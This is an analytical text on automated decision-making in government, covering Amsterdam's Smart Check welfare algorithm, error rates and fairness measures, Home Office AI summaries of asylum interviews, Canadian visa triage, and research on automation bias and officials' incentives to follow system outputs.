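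A program then searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels in the training records. Amsterdam used an explainable boosting machine, which calculates each feature's contribution to the score separately and adds them up, so staff can see which features raised a particular score. Finally, the designers set a threshold, the score above which a case is treated differently. Smart Check sent applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

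Smart Check's score estimated how closely an application resembled others that officials had once found worth investigating. It could not settle whether the applicant was entitled to welfare, because that decision requires evidence about the applicant's own circumstances. If officials had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to wrongly flag that group more often too, even without a feature for ethnicity. The training records also omitted everyone officials had never investigated, including people whose errors they had missed. A good explanation from the applicant would not change the score unless it altered one of the 15 features.

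When the law changes, programmers can rewrite a hand-written rule as soon as they know the new conditions, but an agency may need years to collect enough decisions under the new law to train a model.

### One right flag in five

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the claims it flags, because irregular claims are usually rare. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are irregular, and its model flags 60 per cent of the irregular claims and only 5 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 1,200 of the 2,000 irregular claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 regular ones, so only about one in five flagged claims is irregular.

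That is still ten times better than picking claims at random, so the model may be useful for choosing which claims to check. But an official who presumes wrongdoing whenever a claim is flagged will usually be mistaken.

Moving the threshold changes the balance between wrong flags and missed cases. The middle row of the table below shows the example above. The other rows assume that the model flags 30 per cent of irregular claims and 1 per cent of regular ones at a higher threshold, and 80 per cent of irregular claims and 15 per cent of regular ones at a lower threshold.

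| Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Irregular claims missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 600 | 980 | 1,400 | 38% |
| Middle | 1,200 | 4,900 | 800 | 20% |
| Lower | 1,600 | 14,700 | 400 | 10% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the lower one finds 400 more irregular claims but also produces 9,800 more wrong flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a wrong flag affects the person flagged. A clerk might only check a payslip, but Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* rightly treats the choice of acceptable error rates as a value judgement, but a manager can make that choice by changing one number, without amending any regulation.

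The calculation also shows why a model can do well in testing and badly in use. If half of all claims were irregular, 92 per cent of the claims the same model flagged would be irregular. In Amsterdam's training records, more than half of the cases were labelled investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients.

### Amsterdam's experiment

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. It tested Smart Check, the algorithm it built for this, unusually thoroughly and later opened it to outside scrutiny. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying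 to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis.

The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate.

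The city then ran the model on about a year of applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals.

That result depends on how one measures fairness. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model flagged about 53 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 in every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong (40 per cent, against 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants). When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all such measures at once.

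Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged in each group as a share of the whole group. Holstege and colleagues, auditing the student grants, instead compared how often each group was classed as high-risk, because adverse effects on a group matter in European discrimination law. Neither measure determines whether a system is lawful. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test.

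To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training records. It gave cases worth investigating less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if the person had a Western one, and did the opposite for the other cases. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared on the measure the city had chosen. But the gap in how often flags were mistaken grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

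The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few public bodies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against different groups, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

In 2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. That would be easy to fix and would explain the extra flags, but it would not explain the reversal. With so few applications, some of the reversal could be chance. City staff also decided which flags were wrong, so their own bias, if any, could have affected the measurement.

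The project manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent about €500,000. The city last edited its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use. It left in the claims that Smart Check treated most groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff.

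Stopping was defensible, since the city could not show that the model worked or that it did not discriminate. But returning to the caseworkers was also a decision, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out. The city's own tests had found the caseworkers' process to be biased, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in welfare decisions.

### Generated text

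Large language models produce a third kind of output, which is text, such as draft letters or the summaries of asylum interviews that Britain's Home Office has tried. The model learns patterns from a large body of writing, then generates text a fragment at a time, guided by instructions and any documents that staff supply. It can leave out an important fact or add one that isn't in the file, and the passages with these errors read as smoothly as the rest.

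A summary may give an official no score to question and no written rule to check. The official can compare it with the original interview, but doing so for every case takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save. It can also be hard to recognise that someone chose what the summary emphasises. For example, an instruction to "list inconsistencies in the applicant's account" will produce a different picture from an instruction to summarise the applicant's reasons for fleeing.

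### Discretion moves to the designers

The three kinds of output differ in who makes the value choices, what an official can inspect and how errors spread:

| Output | Who makes the value choices | What an official can inspect | Which errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a hand-written rule | Legislators, and the staff who interpret the law or choose risk criteria | The inputs, and the rule if the agency shares it | The same wrong result for everyone with the same relevant facts |
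| Learned score | The people who choose the label, records, features, fairness measure and threshold | The score, and sometimes the features that raised it | Too many wrong flags or missed cases in particular groups |
| Generated text | The supplier that trained the model, and the staff who write its instructions | The text, by comparing it with the source documents | Similar omissions or slants, mixed with isolated mistakes |

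These choices resemble the discretion that Lipsky found among frontline staff, but designers make them in advance and for thousands of people at once. Zouridis and colleagues saw the same shift of discretion towards designers in large Dutch agencies. An official who disagrees with a colleague's judgement can argue about the case in front of them, but someone who disagrees with a threshold has to find out who set it, and may see nothing unusual in the case itself.

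The law limits how far an agency can delegate its discretion. Roehl and Crompvoets explain that an agency cannot transfer responsibility for a decision to a software supplier. If legislation requires the agency to consider individual circumstances, it cannot leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from guidelines. These principles keep the agency answerable, but they do not show which staff member made a particular choice.

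Elected representatives may also hear of such choices late. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start, after years of development, and felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked. The judges in Johnson's case could at least read the disputed rule in published regulations and examine what the minister had been told about it. Journalists could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam promptly granted a request for its documents and code. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to obtain similar material in other investigations.

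## How the system's output enters the official's work

Most officials never see the rule or model behind an output. They see what the system's designers put on the screen, with some way to agree or disagree. The same calculation can reach an official as a warning, a number, a proposed refusal or a finished letter, and some of these take more work to check or reject than others.

### Six forms of output

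Take the invented disability allowance again, and an applicant who declared less income than the tax records show. The agency could present the case in any of these ways:

| Form | What the official sees | What the official does not see | Work needed to follow it | Work needed to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A warning that the income may be wrong | The strength of the suspicion, and errors in applications without a flag | Investigate | Dismiss the warning, perhaps with a note |
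| Score | "Risk: 0.71" | How many people with that score turn out to be entitled | Do what the threshold requires | Justify an exception |
| Recommended outcome | "Refuse" | How close the case was, and the argument for a grant | Click | Give reasons, or get a supervisor's permission |
| Pre-filled draft | A complete refusal letter | The letter that would grant the claim | Sign | Write another letter |
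| Summary | One page about sixty pages of medical reports | Whatever the software left out | Carry on with the case | Go back to the reports |
| Place in a queue | This application, ahead of the others | The applications further down | Open it | Look for a different case, if the system allows it |

Unlike other outputs, a flag usually means extra work for the official who follows it. A busy official therefore has a reason to dismiss it, though if the suspicion later proves correct, the file will show who did so. The absence of a flag can matter as much. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) describes a system at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, that marks possible sham marriages with a red or green light. An official can dispute a red light but has no particular reason to look further at a case marked green.

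A draft goes further than a recommendation because it also supplies the reasons. An official who sees only "Refuse" still has to write the refusal, and may discover while writing it that the evidence is thin. If the letter is already written, the official has to look for that weakness deliberately. In December 2025, the Home Office was working on a letter-writing assistant for asylum cases, its minister Alex Norris said in a parliamentary answer (Norris (2025), in *Asylum*).

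### Rejecting a recommendation

The Home Office also has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which suggests which case an official should take up next and what action to consider. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), on a freedom of information dispute, records the department's description of the tool. IPIC runs on hand-written rules, not a trained model. The rules pick out records that meet certain conditions, managers can narrow the selection, and the tool lists the results in order of priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

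The Home Office says officials are free to disagree with the system's recommendations. It sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation does not start any action, because somebody still has to enter it in the main casework system.

Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service, *The Guardian* found the same in those materials, and officials who reject a recommendation write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons. Because both accounts rely on the same materials, they don't independently confirm each other. But they are compatible with what the Home Office told the ICO, since a department can encourage officials to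 reject recommendations and still make rejecting slower than accepting.

Asking officials to explain why they rejected the tool's output can help developers find a bad rule, and it discourages officials from discarding awkward cases. But if only rejections need an explanation, the department learns only why staff disagree with the tool. Its records then don't show whether an official who accepted the output studied the file or just clicked.

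An official who disagrees with a recommendation probably spends more time reading the file than filling in the extra form. Suppose an official receives 40 recommendations a day and needs six minutes to read each file and three minutes to explain each rejection. Reading every file and rejecting eight recommendations takes four hours and 24 minutes, while accepting all 40 unread takes a few minutes. Abolishing the explanations would save only 24 minutes. The requirement to explain matters most to an official who has read the file and is undecided.

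Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens could stay in Britain after Brexit. The Home Office says IPIC never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail, and only suggests which case to move forward. The ICO read the withheld material and accepted the Home Office's account, but it was ruling on whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, and did not examine how officials use the tool. The two descriptions may conflict less than they seem to, because a rule could prompt an official to review someone's bail conditions without proposing new ones.

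Even a tool that only ranks cases affects the people in them. Someone at the top of an enforcement list may face action long before someone in similar circumstances near the bottom. An official can reject the case on the screen but has no option to object that a different case should have been shown instead.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to turn each asylum interview transcript into a short document. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and an official has to weigh them before deciding whether to grant protection.

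The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week pilots of the tool in 2024. Sixty officials used it in the first and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Officials with summaries finished the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. The department calls this a 32 per cent saving, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. A sample of decisions did about equally well in quality checks whether or not the official had used a summary.

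However, technical specialists read every summary before the officials in the pilot did, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The reassuring result about decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that an expert had already passed. The 23-minute saving for the deciding officials also excludes the time the specialists spent reading.

Of the 26 users who answered the survey after the first phase, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. None of the 11 officials interviewed believed the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, because people cannot easily notice how missing a fact affected their decision.

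The summaries also gave no references to the interview transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Officials who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source, and some said they saved little time as a result.

### After the pilot

The tool began operating on 27 April 2026. Most of what the public knows about its use since then comes from the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, who questioned the department for six months. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, draws on parliamentary answers, freedom of information responses and letters from two ministers, Norris (22 June) and Norris's successor, Anna Turley (7 August).

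Specialists checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed, which leaves 19 without a reported result. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed (15 per cent of the original sample). The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes Open Rights Group's conclusion that both rates are well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

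Specialists applied different tests during and after the pilot. In the pilot, they removed summaries for inaccuracy or missing information. Under the newer marking form, as Illingworth describes it, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores badly for factual consistency. Relevance, which includes whether the summary omits the most important facts, is scored separately, and a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A specialist might still fail a summary with a serious omission by judging it not useful. Because the tests differed, the figures cannot show whether the tool became worse after the pilot. But specialists rejected at least one in seven of the summaries they checked, while officials were using others that nobody had checked.

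Open Rights Group also says that the specialists examined just 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated. This is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The calculation divides the 203 examined by about 70,000, which is four months of asylum cases at 17,515 a month. However, the tool was in use for only a few days of April, and counting three months of cases would raise the share to about 0.4 per cent. If officials did not produce a summary for every case, the share was higher still.

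The share of summaries checked was probably small. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, puts the department's target for routine checks at 2 per cent of decisions and 2 per cent of interviews. A random sample of 203 would be enough to estimate an error rate, but it would leave nearly every faulty summary in use.

Officials can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. The claimant is best placed to notice an omission and may correct the record of the interview, but does not see the summary. Norris told Parliament on 27 April that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and Illingworth quotes Turley's letter as confirming that claimants "are not specifically told" about AI. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights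 Group argues that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law.

### The Home Office's defence

The department's main answer is that officials still read everything. In a written answer of 28 April, the minister said that nobody can use the tool to decide a claim, that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Norris also relied on those checks in a June letter, as Illingworth reports, and Turley repeated the point in August.

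Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping pages, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. The pilot relied on officials' own logs of their time, so it could not show whether they read faster or read less.

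The quality checks are a weaker defence than they seem because they test the official's decision. A checker can find that the official considered every document without comparing the summary with the transcript. The checking itself is also often unsatisfactory. Tuckett reports that when senior caseworkers reviewed work by the specialists who assess decisions, they found only 38 per cent of it satisfactory in the year to October 2025.

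It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent below the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29 per cent. Many things affect those figures, so they do not show that the summaries slowed the work, but they also do not support the claim that saving 23 minutes on a transcript leads to quicker decisions for claimants.

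### Searching for country policy

The second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the department's policy notes in response to officials' questions about conditions in a claimant's country. It reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. In a pilot the previous autumn, 50 officials used it and 30 did not. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

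Unlike the interview summaries, the tool's answers came with references, and users said they got enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. The department also designed the tool so that officials have to open the full policy note before relying on it. This makes an answer fairly easy to check, but it does not help an official who asks too narrow a question or never learns that another note was relevant.

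Of the 252 officials who answered the inspectorate's survey in summer 2025, 38 per cent had used the search tool and 56 per cent had used no AI tool. These figures suggest that Open Rights Group is wrong to describe both tools as "being used in every asylum decision", at least for the search tool's first weeks. Among officials who rated the AI tools they had tried, about half agreed that the information was accurate and relevant. Tuckett found that the search tool's reliability "varied".

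Checks on the search tool have since been reduced. Norris told Parliament on 13 April 2026 that it had no standard operating procedure, although officials had received training, and that specialists were still testing it. The testing had stopped by August, according to a statement from Turley reported by the Electronic Immigration Network.

Inspectors found that some staff had inappropriately used two tools the department had not approved, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. An unapproved tool is harder to question later because the file may contain its text without showing where the text came from.

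### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses software to decide how much attention an application gets. In 2018 it began sorting online visitor visa applications from China and India with a model based on past decisions, and in 2022 it extended the method to visitor visa applications from other countries. The model could approve a routine application on eligibility, which includes whether the visitor is likely to leave on time. An officer still checked admissibility, such as whether the applicant had a criminal record. Officers assessed both eligibility and admissibility in the remaining applications, and the model could not refuse anyone.

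That seems a cautious way to automate, since no applicant loses a visa because of the software alone. But removing the easy approvals changes the pile that officers work through. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 applicants should be refused, and that the software approves 600 applications, six of them wrongly:

| Group | Applications | Should be refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
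| Approved by software | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Left to officers | 400 | 144 | 36% |

Officers who used to see one weak application in seven now see more than one in three. They may come to expect problems, and they see fewer ordinary applications to compare with the unusual ones. An application from someone with an irregular income but good reasons for travelling will tend to end up among the weak ones.

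Officers who know how the triage works may also treat an application's presence in their pile as a warning. Applications in that pile do deserve refusal more often, but the model sorted them using facts that are mostly in the file already. An officer who counts both an irregular income and the lack of automatic approval against the applicant has counted the same fact twice.

The effect on applicants also depends on how the department uses the time saved. If it keeps all its officers on eligibility checks, they can give each remaining application two and a half times as much attention, which might help an unusual applicant explain their case. If it cuts officers' hours in proportion, the remaining applicants get no more attention than before and may still meet more suspicion. Either way, officers might question one person about a small inconsistency in their form, while someone with the same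 inconsistency passes the eligibility check without an officer looking at it.

The six mistaken approvals are hard to find unless the department has officers assess a random sample of cases from scratch. Without that sample, a later model trained on these results would learn from its predecessor's approvals as if officers had made them. Binns and Veale's warning about selective automation in multi-stage profiling applies here, although the people whose cases are left to software are the ones who benefit.

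Britain used a more visible kind of triage until 2020, when the Home Office dropped it after a legal challenge. The tool rated visa applications red, amber or green based on nationality and other factors, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Officers therefore saw a risk rating before reading anything about the applicant. A department can avoid this by hiding the rating, but officers may still guess it if they receive only certain applications.

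### Before or after the output

The Home Office uses the phrase "human in the loop" for both its asylum tools, but the phrase does not specify where in the process the human is. The Dutch food inspectors whom de Boer and Raaphorst surveyed came before the output, supplying the observations from which the software produced a verdict. Someone in that position largely controls the facts but may have little control over their consequences. If they cannot change the result, their work would probably not count as meaningful human involvement under the British test, however skilled it was.

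An official who uses the system's output can change the result, but starts from facts that somebody or something else has selected. In the asylum pilot, specialists saw the software's summaries before the official did, and could stop a bad one from influencing the official. Checking a sample later can improve the tool, but it doesn't help a claimant whose case an official has already decided.

The same official may also work on a case both before and after the software does. In the inspectorate's survey, 73 per cent of asylum officials said they always or often worked under the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews a claimant also decides the claim. These officials heard the account before the software summarised it, so they have some chance of noticing if the summary leaves out a threat or an arrest. A colleague who takes over the file has only the documents. Such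 handovers are probably common, because asylum decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year in the period to May 2025, typically after about 11 months.

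## Why officials short of time follow the output

When an official signs a wrong refusal that the software recommended, the file seldom shows why. The official may have overlooked a payslip that contradicted the output, had no time to open the file, or noticed the mistake but feared trouble for overriding the system. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that grouping such causes under the word "over-reliance" leads organisations to choose the wrong remedy, often training or a new procedure. Training will not give an official with too many cases the time to read them, though it may help one who misunderstands the software.

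### Attention

Much of the early evidence on attention comes from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

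The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students with the aid followed it 65 per cent of the time. Automation bias includes both omission errors, in which people miss an event because the system doesn't announce it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction.

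The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent on average when it was 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain these results. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more commission errors (the correlation was 0.66). But they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

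The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 without it. They got about eleven more of the 88 ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the other twelve. An agency that measured only average accuracy would rightly conclude that such a tool helped, but could miss that it introduced errors that unaided staff hardly ever made.

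Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in a set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such findings in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They distinguished automation bias from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and argued that attention explains much of both. People who only have to watch a system usually notice when it fails. They miss more failures when other tasks compete for their attention, especially if the system has been consistently reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey found both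 problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

A second person may not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction and training students that they must verify made no difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on omissions. Requiring a second signature on every refusal may therefore not double the scrutiny.

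Students have little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft, however, and officials may take more care with decisions about real people. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks. The effect was much weaker where experts did a task from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. This suggests that much automation bias in experiments occurs because participants have no incentive to check. But officials can lack that incentive too, if their employer rewards them mainly for speed.

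### Time for eleven checks

The frontline staff Lipsky described coped with too many clients by sorting them into types. When an automated system labels a client "high risk", it supplies the type ready-made, and an official with a heavy caseload may have no time to question it.

Suppose an official has 400 minutes to decide 40 cases, each with a recommended outcome. Signing a case takes 4 minutes. Checking it fully against the original records and then signing it takes 25. Signing all 40 takes 160 minutes, which leaves 240 for checking. Each full check adds 21 minutes, so the official can check at most 11 cases and has to sign the other 29 without checking them.

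Suppose that two of the 40 outputs are wrong. If the official picks cases to check at random, they will examine 2 × 11/40, or 0.55, wrong outputs a day on average. On about half of all days they will examine neither. These figures assume that the official is never careless and never takes a break. Even then, they will correct at most 0.55 errors a day on average, because a full check can miss an error.

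The caseload makes a large difference:

| Cases per day | Full checks possible | Chance that a given wrong output gets a full check |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 11 | 28% |
| 60 | 7 | 12% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

A real official would open the cases that looked odd rather than choose at random. This helps when a wrong output looks odd, as when the software counts two wages in one month, but much less when the software has used an out-of-date address, because the result may look ordinary.

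Software can also use up some of the time it saves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who had to do extra "repair work" after algorithms disrupted their procedures, while still short of time and under pressure from their organisation. If such work took an hour of the imaginary official's day, the official could do eight full checks instead of 11.

Time pressure affects how people use outputs as well as how many they can check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. But participants gave the advice more weight when they were rushed, and the bias appeared to do more damage. Time pressure also clearly hurt their performance without AI, and less clearly with it. Whether an output is good or bad may therefore matter more when the person using it is rushed.

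Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took more effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Annotation is far less serious than refusing someone a benefit, but an official with 40 cases may have stronger reasons to save effort.

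### Targets and blame

A manager who sets a target of 40 cases a day has in effect decided that officials will sign 29 of them without a full check, even if the office manual requires them to read everything. An official who ignores the target and checks every case will finish only 16, and will look slow if the manager counts only completed cases.

Checking also brings few visible successes. If one output in 20 is wrong, an official who checks at random needs an average of 20 full checks to reach each wrong one, which takes 420 extra minutes, or more than a working day. Most checks only confirm the software's recommendation, which makes it tempting to skip the next one.

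Even an official who has done the check and believes the output is wrong may still follow it, for fear of blame. A simple model shows how. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong. Let *A* be the personal cost to the official of following a wrong output, and *B* the personal cost of overriding a correct one. Following the output costs the official *pA* on average, and overriding it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. An official who cares only about these costs will override if

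*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If following a wrong output and overriding a correct one are equally bad for the official, the official overrides whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. But suppose overriding a correct output is four times as bad, so that *B* is four times *A*. The official then overrides only if the chance of error exceeds 80 per cent, and will follow an output they believe is 70 per cent likely to be wrong. Following it has an expected loss of 0.7*A*, while overriding it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4*A*, or 1.2*A*. This official was attentive and judged the evidence correctly, so a course on automation bias would not change the decision.

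There are good reasons to think *B* is often larger. An official who followed the system can say that any colleague would have done the same, while one who overrode it has put their own judgement on record. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) cites research suggesting that people feel less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a human, which could also reduce the consequences for an official who follows a bad output. Those consequences also depend on how likely anyone is to discover the mistake. If few wrongly refused claimants appeal, *A* is small even when the refusal harms them seriously.

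The extra work of an override also raises the threshold. If the burden of explaining a rejection on the screen is *c*, the threshold becomes (*B* + *c*) / (*A* + *B*). Once *c* is as large as *A*, the official gains nothing by overriding, even when certain that the output is wrong.

The consequences of a mistake can differ sharply depending on whether an official overrides the output or follows it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool used by child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. A supervisor who wants to close a report scored 18 or higher without an investigation must go through an override process. If the supervisor is wrong to close it, a child may be seriously harmed. An unnecessary investigation can be an ordeal for a family, but it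 is less likely to end the supervisor's career.

Many officials care about the people whose cases they decide, an important motive that the model leaves out. An official who would feel guilty about a wrongful refusal has a larger *A* than the disciplinary rules alone would suggest. The model also assumes that the official can roughly estimate *p*, which usually requires a check. Without one, the imaginary official knows only that 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and overriding on that basis would make sense only if *A* were more than 19 times *B*. In most cases, therefore, officials follow the output because they lack the time to check it, before fear of blame has any effect.

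### Knowledge and skill

Knowing what went into an output helps officials judge whether it is wrong. Kawakami's team spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The tool had been in use for about five years, but most of the staff knew very little about how it worked. The county had published documents about the model but deliberately gave its workers minimal information, because it feared they would enter data in ways that produced the score they wanted.

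The staff tried to work out how the tool calculated its scores. They placed informal bets on what a score would be, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They often guessed well, but not always. Many believed, for example, that more people in a report meant a higher score. That was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 without any apparent change to the information. Another worker compared using the tool to having "religious faith".

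Officials who knew little about the tool did not always follow it. Some distrusted it because its scores surprised them, and one said they would pay more attention to the score if they knew more about it. An official who cannot see the reasons for a surprising score has no good way to tell whether it reflects something important or is a mistake. They also have little to write on an override form except that they disagree.

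Officials' skills may also fade. Aviation Today argued that a pilot who sometimes switches off the computer to practise flying is probably better at monitoring it the rest of the time. Similarly, benefits officials who spend years approving drafts and seldom work out a claim from the beginning could become worse at checking those drafts. Where staff turnover is high, as among Britain's asylum decision-makers, many officials may never acquire the skill, because they learn the job with the tool already in use.

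An employer controls many of these conditions. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits of staff and neglected the context in which they work. This mixed-methods study of a profiling algorithm in Poland's public employment services identified four groups of factors that shape frontline oversight: policy, organisational, professional and technological.

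In the imaginary benefits office, policy might determine which outputs an official may override, and organisation would include the target of 40 cases. Professionalism could cover both officials' training to spot a bad medical report and their belief that they should read it. Technology would include what the screen shows. Two offices with the same software and equally conscientious staff could still differ greatly in how much checking they do. An inquiry limited to why one official missed an error will overlook most of these factors.

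### When following the output is reasonable

Following an output is often the right choice. If the software is usually correct and the official has no relevant information that the software lacks, overriding it on a hunch will probably make the results worse. Suppose again that 38 of 40 outputs are right, and that each case has only two possible outcomes. If an official reverses five outputs, including both wrong ones, they correct two decisions and spoil three, leaving only 37 right. If all errors are equally serious, overrides improve the results only when more than half of them are correct.

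Officials are most likely to reach that standard when they know something relevant that the system does not. In Allegheny County, call screeners sometimes recognised what they called retaliation reports, in which parents in a custody dispute repeatedly reported each other. The screeners believed that each new report raised the score, whether or not the child was in danger. A screener who had spoken to the people involved had good reason to discount such a score.

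People can also reject useful outputs, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, participants could earn money by relying on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People seem to forgive human errors more easily than similar errors by a machine. An official who catches one absurd output may therefore ignore later outputs that are good.

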